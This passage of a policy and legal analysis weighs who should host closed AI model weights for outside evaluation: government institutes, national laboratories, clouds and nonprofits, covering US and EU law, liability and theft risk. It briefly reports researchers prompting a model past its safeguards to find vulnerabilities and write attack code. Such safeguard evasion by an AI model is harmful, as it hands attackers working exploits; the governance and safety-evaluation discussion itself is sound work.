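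Lutnick's letter cited the danger that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting the order as excessive, but its test with weaker models is reasonable.

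The government did all this without holding the weights. Refusing to let an institute host its model therefore gives a developer little protection against a similar order. But holding the weights would let the government keep using a model after the developer had objected.

Anthropic had already fought the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. As RUSI recounts, the government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. A developer that serves its model through an interface can cut off access when it objects to a use, but if the government holds a readable copy, the developer has to rely on its contract and the courts. A hardware enclave with the developer's own key would help, but less than with most hosts, because a state that owns the building has the time and skills to attack the hardware physically.

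CAISI's place in government makes this harder. It has its own director but is part of the Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads and which issued the order against Anthropic. Nothing indicates that a CAISI test prompted the order, and Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But a developer cannot expect the institute to hide a serious finding from the head of its own department, and would be wrong to ask. The developer may instead try to limit what the institute can find, for example by withholding the weights.

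Anthropic responded by promising the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power, but it did not offer the weights. OpenAI also made a concession in June, when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

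Both companies were under pressure, so their behaviour is poor evidence of trust. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The law firm Ropes & Gray is more cautious, warning that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become expected practice. If that happens, developers might eventually hand over weights because refusing had become too risky. For now, the events of June 2026 most likely mean that developers will give this government broad access to a model's behaviour but keep the weights. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile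 truce", which is a weak basis for long-term custody.

### Free of developers' money, but not of ministers

An institute can publish an unwelcome finding without losing a client or a donor. It still needs developers to grant it access, because all of CAISI's agreements are voluntary. It therefore has some of the same reasons to be tactful as METR, though a government-backed institute is harder for developers to refuse than a nonprofit.

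Political pressure is the more immediate threat to CAISI's independence. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had earlier left the director's job after four days, reportedly because officials pushed him out.

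Any pause was short or partial, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and followed it with assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Since June, every model assessment on NIST's news list has concerned a Chinese model. Politics may explain this, but confidentiality may too, because CAISI doesn't need permission to write about weights that anyone can download. Either way, outsiders have learned little from CAISI's recent tests of American closed models.

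The institute's remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty is awkward for a neutral host, particularly if a European evaluator wanted to use the enclave to check whether an American model met European rules. A British or Singaporean institute would not have this conflict, and its government has less power over an American developer. But the weights would then have to leave America, or stay there on machines the institute does not own.

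Developers' distrust should arguably count for less than it usually does, because a public custodian answers to legislators, courts and eventually voters, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners and a nonprofit to its board and donors. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, publicly asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Critics of the secret framework sued federal agencies in September (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). Neither route could have been used in quite the same way against OpenMined or Google Cloud.

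On this view, a host is useful partly because it has the power to restrain a developer. If a test in an enclave shows that a model can help with a devastating cyberattack, the public would want somebody to act on it. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to let the EU's AI Office in precisely because it is a regulator, so this kind of distrust may mean only that the inspector has some authority.

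I find no good answer to this where the rules are public.

 

However, the argument depends on those rules being public. The EU's powers rest on a published law, so a court or legislator can check whether officials have followed it. The American framework is secret, and its threshold is classified. If senators cannot read the conditions for storing a model, they have no way to tell whether anyone has broken them. Publishing the rules for admission, logging and export would make a government host more accountable to evaluators and developers without revealing any test questions. It would also help to separate the institute's hosting staff from the officials who impose export controls, although both would still answer to the same president.

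### What would outside academics gain?

The institutes currently test models mainly for their own governments. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators from other agencies to take part, but the announcement of those agreements includes no similar provision for university researchers. An academic who wants to study a closed model's internals still has to persuade its developer to grant access.

If an institute hosted the weights, academics could apply to a public body for access instead. They might get model versions with reduced safeguards, which developers already give to CAISI, and computing power that few universities can afford. They could also check the institute's own findings, which outsiders currently have to take largely on trust. Developers would have to agree to this, because permission for government staff to test a model does not automatically extend to visiting academics.

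NIST's programme for testing models on hidden data, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), is more open to outsiders, who can submit a model or a hidden dataset with a task. NIST (2026) calls itself a "neutral 3rd party" and promises to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. A university group could therefore learn how several models perform on its data without showing the data to the models' developers. In its *AITE FAQ*, NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that is sensitive but not classified.

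AITE is still far from being an enclave for frontier weights. It began in July 2026 with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from one model. Participants receive scores, not activations, and the first phase will accept only a very limited number of further models and tests. But its queue and published results serve academics better than an invitation from a developer does. An institute could offer both, along with an interface like NDIF's for studying a model's internals.

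Academics would also need a right to publish that ministers cannot suspend. Otherwise, a new executive order could stop a researcher from releasing the results of a year-long study done inside a government enclave. The institute could guarantee this right in the access agreement, which would set a deadline for removing secrets and require a written reason for each removal.

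## What can national laboratories host that others cannot?

Like CAISI, a national laboratory belongs to the government, but it can keep a model on its own computers behind its own guards. The United States has 17 of these laboratories, which the Department of Energy oversees and contractors usually run. A company called Triad National Security, for example, manages Los Alamos in New Mexico for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the nuclear arsenal. If Los Alamos held a developer's weights, the custodian would in practice be a contractor working in government buildings.

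The laboratory has about 18,000 employees, many with security clearances, and its supercomputers have no connection to the internet. It can therefore offer the physical protection that a rented enclave lacks.

### The weights in the briefcases

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The laboratory planned from the start to move the machine to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), Microsoft would help deploy the model.

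In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. On 28 August 2025, the laboratory announced that the model was running on the classified network.

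Venado is big enough for almost any model. It has 2,560 chips, each combining a CPU with an H100-generation GPU. This is nearly 200 times the number needed just to load a model with a trillion weights.

The three laboratories wanted o3 for their own research, including work on how plutonium ages. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos announced any way for outside evaluators to apply. The deployment is good evidence that a developer will place closed weights at a national laboratory, but it doesn't indicate whether the developer would let outsiders study them there.

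OpenAI also had reasons to accept the Los Alamos deal that would not apply to an evaluation. It gained a prominent government user, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* interprets the deal as part of the company's effort to work with the new Trump administration. o3 was also already on sale to the public when the briefcases arrived, whereas evaluators often want unreleased models.

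A year into the arrangement, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that use of the models on Venado had increased. Los Alamos is also due to receive two more supercomputers built for AI, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Vox expected them in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Its announcement is about the hardware and doesn't mention commercial models.

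### Who controls a model behind the fence?

OpenAI and Los Alamos have not said publicly who holds any decryption keys, who can delete the weights or who installs updates. Because the network is closed, OpenAI can't monitor, update or switch off the model remotely. To do any of these things, it presumably has to send someone with a clearance or ask the laboratory. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its own cleared researchers, but it did not promise a veto.

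A hardware enclave could in principle keep the weights encrypted even here, but a closed network can't reach a key-release service on the developer's premises. The developer would need to put that service inside the laboratory and find employees with security clearances to run it. Nothing published about Venado mentions an enclave. If there isn't one, the laboratory's administrators can probably read the weights, and OpenAI is relying on the contract and the laboratory's secrecy practices to protect them.

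OpenAI may also find it hard to get its model back. Vox describes the data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests as training material for AI. If the laboratory fine-tuned o3 on those data, the new weights might contain weapons secrets, and OpenAI could not take them back. Even an unaltered copy would be on a classified machine's disks, which the laboratory would be more likely to destroy than return.

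Like CAISI, a laboratory does not depend on developers' money, but it may come to need their models. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for o3 was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". A laboratory that uses OpenAI's models in its weapons work has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, as METR does.

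It also has its own plans for the weights. Los Alamos staff talked to Vox about using AI to find safer explosives and make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for AI at the laboratories, has 26 challenges, seven of which concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American. After its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic, for one, would want to know what else a weapons laboratory might do with a model sent for testing.

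Outside researchers risk losing access to a national laboratory's machines. Scientists used Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer in its first year for research on new materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid, but a number of those projects lost access when the laboratory moved the machine to its secure network. The laboratory says it had always intended the move. An academic planning a year-long study would still be wise to get a written commitment on how long the machine will be available.

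### When the questions themselves are secret

These drawbacks may be worth accepting for some tests. To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to ask about real design problems and know the right answers. The answers are secret, and even a list of good questions would show a hostile state which problems matter, so the evaluator can't type the questions into the developer's ordinary interface.

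The model's replies are a problem too, because American law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A model that did well on the test would generate restricted information on whatever machine it ran on. Bringing the model to a facility that can hold such information is much easier than clearing the developer's whole data centre.

AVERI could reasonably accept an imperfect enclave in the Gemini pilot because, at worst, it would have had to write new prompts. A government could not reasonably take the same risk with questions about warheads.

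For testing a model on nuclear weapons questions, a national laboratory's expertise is probably a better reason to choose it than its physical security. The weapons laboratories employ people who can judge whether a model's answer would work and ask follow-up questions that a prepared benchmark would miss. The test itself could take place elsewhere, since CAISI's agreements already support classified testing and cloud companies run classified data centres for American agencies.

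The case is weaker in biology, where researchers can often use a harmless substitute. Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI ran a laboratory study in which the task was to get *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and then purify it. Los Alamos reports that OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while the laboratory contributed technical expertise and experimental design. The study found ways AI can help novices carry out complex biological experiments, for good or harmful purposes. Los Alamos published this openly, and its scientists could have learned the same thing with the weights still on OpenAI's servers.

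A model might give more or less help with a dangerous organism than with insulin. Some of the tests that would settle this need secret information or a secure host. Many others need only careful experimental design, and running every test in a classified room would hide useful results for no good reason.

Cyber tests also vary in how much secrecy they need. Secrecy makes sense for a test that uses an unfixed software flaw, because anyone who reads the question learns about the flaw. It isn't needed for a test built on old, published flaws. In any case, the June 2026 order gives the NSA the lead in classified cyber testing, and the NSA has a more obvious claim to expertise in hacking than a nuclear laboratory does.

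Little of this applies to most white-box research. Developing a probe for deception, or studying whether a model recognises that it is being tested, does not normally involve government secrets. Such work needs the weights and a good interface, and a classified network makes both harder to reach.

### A bill that would make developers hand over weights

OpenAI sent o3 to Los Alamos voluntarily. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would let the Department of Energy demand a model. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the Secretary of Energy could change that threshold only with Congress's approval.

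The Secretary would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to take part and supply whatever materials the programme needed. The bill lists the kinds of material that the Secretary could request:

- the model's underlying code;
- its training data;
- its weights;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

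A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill names no laboratory or other location for the weights, and it has no rules on encryption, how many copies the department may make or when it must delete them. The Secretary could send the weights to Los Alamos, rent a hardware enclave or leave them with the developer. Since the bill lists weights among the things a request "may include", the Secretary could also decide not to request them. This flexibility might be useful, but developers would have to accept a duty to hand over their most valuable property before knowing who would guard it.

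Developers would also have reason to worry about the programme's duty to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, because the bill mentions "potential nationalization" as one. A company would be giving its weights to a department whose duties included considering whether the government should take over the company's work. That may be a proper subject for a government to study, but it is hard to imagine a developer volunteering its weights under those terms, which is perhaps why the bill relies on fines.

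The most important provision for outside evaluators requires the programme to set up classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations of models, "to the extent feasible". Outsiders with clearances might therefore gain access. But the formal reports on the tests would go to the participating developers, and the department's recommendations would go to Congress. The bill does not require anyone to publish test results.

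MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) strongly supports the bill. But MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill does not require automatic disclosure at those stages, but it may reach further than MIRI suggests. It defines developers to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run for a model intended for commerce, and every such developer must answer the Secretary of Energy's requests. The department could arguably ask for a model's weights before its release, if it knew the model existed.

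The bill's definition of deployment could also cause problems for other hosts. It counts a model as deployed when the developer provides access to it "outside the custody of the developer", which might include sending weights to a nonprofit's enclave. The ban covers only deployment for use in interstate or foreign commerce, so a research study could well fall outside it, but a cautious company lawyer would want an explicit exemption.

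The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it has not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the senators will have to reintroduce it to revive it.

### Getting in without a clearance

A classified host excludes most of the people who study AI models. American clearances normally require US citizenship, which many academics lack, and an investigation that can take months. Applicants also need an official reason to hold a clearance. Keating, a reporter, could visit the computing centre at Los Alamos, but officials did not allow reporters to question the model.

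Researchers who do get in may not be able to share what they found. Government reviewers would have to clear a paper before publication, and they could remove the prompts or outputs that other researchers would need to check it. An evaluator might be able to report that a model failed a safety test but not explain how. Readers would then have to take the finding on trust, which outside evaluation is supposed to make less necessary.

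The laboratory's interests could also affect which questions researchers ask. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that colleagues did not discuss the probability of an AI catastrophe. This evidence comes from a few conversations during one visit, and scientists can study a danger without estimating its probability. But a group that wanted to spend months looking for hidden goals in a model would probably have to argue for time on a machine that weapons scientists also want.

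An unclassified user facility would avoid much of this. The Department of Energy's laboratories have long let outside scientists use expensive equipment such as X-ray sources, particle accelerators and supercomputers. The department's traditional rules for these facilities suit academic research well. Applicants can come from any country or institution, although the laboratory still screens foreign visitors. Reviewers choose proposals on scientific merit. Users pay nothing if they intend to publish their results, and the full cost if they want to keep them private.

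A facility for closed weights could adopt most of these rules. Reviewers from outside the AI companies would decide which studies deserved time, so an evaluator would not need an invitation from the developer. Laboratory staff would guard the machines and run an interface like NDIF's. The publication rule would also discourage secrecy, because if a developer insisted on the right to withhold a study's findings, the facility could treat the work as private and charge for it.

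One difficulty with the plan is that the department does not want its user facilities to compete with private services, and Google and Microsoft already rent out hardware enclaves. The laboratory would have to show that it offered something more, such as guards who could protect the weights from physical attack or an interface that no cloud provides.

The second is developer consent, on which the record at Los Alamos is unclear. Vox reports that scientists used the system for a wide range of research until August 2025, when it moved to the secure network. If that is right, o3's weights may have spent up to three months on an unclassified machine there with OpenAI's consent. But on 28 August the laboratory said the move had happened "earlier this year", which suggests an earlier date, and the weights may have gone straight onto the classified network. OpenAI could settle this by publishing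 the date, and anyone planning an unclassified facility has good reason to ask for it.

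## How does the choice of host change legal exposure?

The people who guard the weights at Los Alamos work on a government site, but most have a private employer. This affects which secrecy laws bind them, who can demand records from them and who pays if they make a mistake. Every host raises similar questions. No known court decision concerns an enclave for model weights, so the answers have to come from case law on subjects such as machine drawings, pesticide data and email.

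The table gives short answers under American law. Entries that say "likely" are inferences, and the rest are based on statutes, decided cases or standard contract terms.

| Host | Does the developer keep its trade secret? | Can the public request records? | Who can compel the host? | Who pays for a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, with reasonable precautions | No | Courts, regulators and Congress | The developer, unless it can recover from the thief or a careless evaluator |
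| Commercial cloud | Likely, under a confidentiality contract | No | The same bodies, even for data stored abroad | Mostly the developer, because standard terms cap the cloud's liability |
| Nonprofit | Likely, under a confidentiality contract | Likely not, unless it keeps records for an agency | The same bodies | The nonprofit up to its assets and insurance; likely the developer beyond that |
| Safety institute | Likely, with a written promise of secrecy | Yes, with exemptions | Congress and courts, though private litigants face extra obstacles | The government, if immunity does not block the claim |
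| National laboratory | Likely, with a written promise of secrecy | Yes for records the government owns, with exemptions | As for an institute, with more secrecy rules | The contractor, often with government reimbursement, or the developer if it signed an indemnity |

### Keeping a secret on someone else's machine

American federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily work it out. The European Union and Britain apply much the same test. The weights of a leading closed model are plainly valuable, so the outcome of a dispute would probably depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

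Giving a trade secret to another company does not forfeit its legal protection. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given drawings of parts to outside manufacturers under confidentiality agreements, without insisting that they return every copy. A federal appeals court sent the case back for trial, reasoning that precautions cost money and the law does not require perfect ones. By that reasoning, a developer should be able to keep trade secret protection with any of the five hosts. A court might still ask why the developer had let a host's administrators read such valuable weights when it could have rented a hardware enclave.

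Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement among the legal safeguards for outside testing. Hurel and colleagues assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. If a third party hosts the enclave, the developer also needs a contract with that host.

The contract should name the people who can access the weights and limit what they may do. It should also forbid reverse engineering, which American trade-secret law otherwise allows. Without that clause, an evaluator who worked out the width of a model's layers from its output probabilities might be free to use the result.

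The contract's deletion terms should cover backups, keys and fine-tuned copies. The duty of confidence should last as long as the weights are secret, because courts can hold an expired agreement against the owner. A federal agency cannot promise to delete everything, because it needs authority from the National Archives to destroy federal records. A contract with an agency should therefore state that the weights remain the developer's property and are not agency records, though a court might not accept that label.

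Developers that have signed the EU's Code have more duties to pass on to a host. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires them to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read those weights, or protect the weights equally well another way. The security duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. If someone steals the weights, the developer must report the breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it. A host that is slow to tell the developer would not make it miss that deadline, but would delay the report, so the contract should require the host to report a suspected breach to the developer within hours.

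### Requests for public records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives American federal agencies a general duty to show the public their records, which private hosts don't have. Anyone can file a request, including a rival developer. Energy Department rules extend this duty to a laboratory contractor's records if the contract makes them government property.

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Weights that a developer gave CAISI under a written promise of privacy would easily meet this test. Other exemptions cover classified information and material that a separate statute protects, such as secrets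 a company supplies under a cooperative research agreement with a federal laboratory.

A Freedom of Information Act exemption allows the agency to withhold records but does not require it to, as the Supreme Court explained in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). To prevent a disclosure, a developer would rely mainly on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. The developer cannot sue under that Act, but it can ask a court to review the agency's decision. The Act's wording probably does not cover the staff of a contractor like Triad, so the developer would have to rely on its contract and ordinary trade-secret law for protection against disclosure by them.

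Academic evaluators may have weaker protection than developers. In *Washington Research Project v. HEW* (1974), a federal appeals court held that a noncommercial scientist's research design was neither a trade secret nor commercial information. A university group's secret test questions could fall outside Exemption 4 for the same reason. NIST has promised to treat submissions as controlled unclassified information, but that label is not itself a ground for refusing a FOIA request. The safest course is for the agency never to obtain readable questions, which a double-blind enclave makes possible.

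Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI, which is part of a government department. The Act's trade-secret exemption requires officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A separate exemption would probably protect the weights better. It covers information received from someone else if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence, and it is not subject to the Act's public-interest test. Britain has no direct equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act, so a developer would normally sue for breach of confidence or under the trade-secret regulations. Singapore has no general freedom-of-information law.

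### When disclosure is a taking of property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to register pesticides. The law allowed the agency to use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and to disclose some of it publicly. The Court asked whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy, and its answer depended on when the company had submitted the data:

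- Before October 1972, the law gave no guarantee of confidentiality, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law promised to protect them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, a new law told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for a registration, had accepted those terms.

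A developer that gave an institute its weights under a statutory guarantee of secrecy would be in much the same position as Monsanto, which gave the EPA trade secrets under such a guarantee between 1972 and 1978. A written promise from the institute without a statutory guarantee would help, but the developer might then have to sue for breach of contract rather than for a taking of its property. The remedy in *Monsanto* was compensation, not an order preventing disclosure, and money is a poor remedy once anyone can download the model.

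Congress could try to avoid paying by making disclosure a known condition of doing business, for example through an amended version of S. 2938, but that might not work. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies submit their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. On this view, permission to sell a lawful product is not a benefit that a state can offer in exchange for a company's secrets.

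If someone stole the weights from a government server, the developer would probably have to claim negligence or breach of contract, because the government would not have decided to use or reveal them.

### What can a host without keys surrender?

Prosecutors, regulators and congressional committees can demand material from a private host. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while Microsoft was resisting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another valid order. If Google moved the weights from its machines in Iowa to its machines in Finland, an American court could still order it to produce them.

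A cloud company without the decryption key would still have the encrypted file, billing records, connection times and any logs kept outside the enclave. The CLOUD Act does not require the company to be able to decrypt the file, so investigators would probably get nothing useful about the model itself. They could, however, learn from the logs who was testing the model and when.

A court might order the company to help in other ways. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help unlock an iPhone, but dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it. No higher court decided whether that order was lawful, so it is unclear whether a judge could make a cloud company attack a customer's enclave.

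Investigators could obtain the weights more easily from whoever holds the decryption key. This is usually the developer, which also has readable copies. If a nonprofit held the only key to an outside copy, it would become the obvious target. British authorities can serve a notice requiring a key-holder to decrypt data or, in some cases, to surrender the key.

In a private lawsuit, a judge can protect the weights while letting the other side's experts study them. The federal court in northern California has a model order for patent cases under which experts read source code on a secured computer in a secured room without internet access, which is essentially the older kind of enclave. Courts can also override a promise to delete data. In 2025, the judge in a New York Times copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

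Government hosts have more protection from private litigants. An agency can forbid its employees to comply with a subpoena, and the litigant must then challenge that refusal. A government laboratory can also invoke secrecy rules. But FOIA's exemptions don't authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress, and other agencies may ask for the weights. The access agreement should therefore specify whether the host can share them.

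Evaluators' unpublished findings have limited protection from subpoenas. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to make two academics give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of Netscape, its rival. In 2012 the same court allowed a subpoena for Boston College's interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army, which British police wanted for a murder investigation. An operator that doesn't keep prompts or activations can't be made to hand them over.

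### What European law requires about location

The European Union has the most explicit power to demand access to a model. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access through interfaces or other technical means, including source code. It does not mention weights or specify where the evaluation should take place.

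Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use, and everything the developer's employees can reach. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's access, which would remove one of the main disadvantages of testing on the developer's own machines.

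The regulation still does not specify where access must take place. Each decision must specify the means and conditions of access, so the Commission could arguably name a neutral enclave, or even ask for a copy of the weights. A developer could reply that access to weights does not mean possession of them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying its weights. Such access would probably meet most scientific needs, but no court has decided whether it would satisfy the regulation.

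The rules on experts may affect the choice of operator too. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, which could count against groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Experts must have security protocols or access to them, so a small university team might qualify by working in another body's enclave.

The Code of Practice is voluntary and covers evaluators working with the developer, not those the Commission appoints. For tests before release, it calls for "adequate access", including activations and gradients where appropriate, but doesn't specify a location. For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is more specific. It allows access through an interface, on-premise access "including transport", hardware provided by the developer, or public download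 of the weights. It is unclear whether "transport" means bringing evaluators to the model or the model to evaluators. A neutral host is not among the listed options, though an interface to one would arguably qualify.

The Commission has begun asking how developers apply these provisions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission was looking at outside evaluators' access and at protection against model theft. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered external evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

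Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent information requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can use Article 92 without first opening formal proceedings, but there is no public sign that it has demanded either company's weights.

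The EU's reach over unreleased models is less certain, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The AI Office and its evaluators have struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, The Next Web reported in July. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, and it would be sensible for that blueprint to settle where the weights should be.

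### Who pays if the weights leak?

Someone who stole the weights would owe the developer damages but might be impossible to find or sue. The developer's next claim would be against the host, and the amount it could recover would depend largely on the contract. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement, for example, limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For a short evaluation, that sum would be trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. A large developer can negotiate a higher limit, but a small evaluator probably cannot.

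A nonprofit can buy cyber insurance to cover an investigation, legal defence and some claims by other parties, but these policies commonly exclude the lost value of a trade secret. Insurers would also find that value hard to estimate, since developers rarely sell a frontier model's weights outright and there are few past losses to study. A nonprofit could realistically insure a fixed amount and limit its liability to that amount. The developer would carry the rest of the risk, which seems fair if it also keeps the decryption key.

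Suing the US government is possible but difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by federal employees but exempts decisions that involve policy judgment, and an agency might argue that its choice of security measures was such a decision. That argument is weaker if an employee published the secret. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court allowed a company to pursue a claim that the drug regulator had posted the company's trade secrets online. Agencies generally cannot promise unlimited compensation in advance, because federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongs much as they could sue a private employer.

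The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors, so a developer would sue Triad over a leak by its staff at Los Alamos. Under its standard management contracts, the Energy Department reimburses contractors for many liabilities to outsiders, but not for those that result from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's managers. Taxpayers could therefore end up paying for the leak. But the department's agreements for privately sponsored work often require the sponsor to indemnify both the government and the contractor, so a developer that accepted such a clause could have to pay for the loss of its own model.

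### What protects a researcher who reports a problem?

No American statute gives outside evaluators general immunity for good-faith findings. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but developers can still sue, and the policy may not cover every kind of AI evaluation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who publishes the same secret in a paper, and many dangerous model behaviours are not illegal anyway. EU trade-secret law goes further by protecting people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

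Measure 3.5 of the Code is closer to what evaluators need after a model's release. Developers promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow conditions on matters such as user data, public safety and responsible disclosure. A developer cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. An evaluator may not be able to enforce these promises in court, because the Code is voluntary. It would be safer to repeat them in the access contract and have the host sign it too, since a host that has not signed the Code could still close an evaluator's account at the developer's request.

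## How does the choice of host affect theft and access by foreign nationals?

Contracts and courts mostly deal with a leak after it has happened. The choice of host also affects how likely a leak is, and it can affect who is allowed to do the research, because American export rules treat people differently by nationality.

### More targets, or a richer one

Every extra site that holds the weights gives a thief another place to try. Suppose each of n sites has the same chance p of a breach in a year, and breaches are independent. The chance that no site is breached is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The values of p below are invented for illustration, because too few thefts of weights are known to estimate p.

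| Yearly chance of a breach at each site (illustrative) | One site | Three sites | Five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% |

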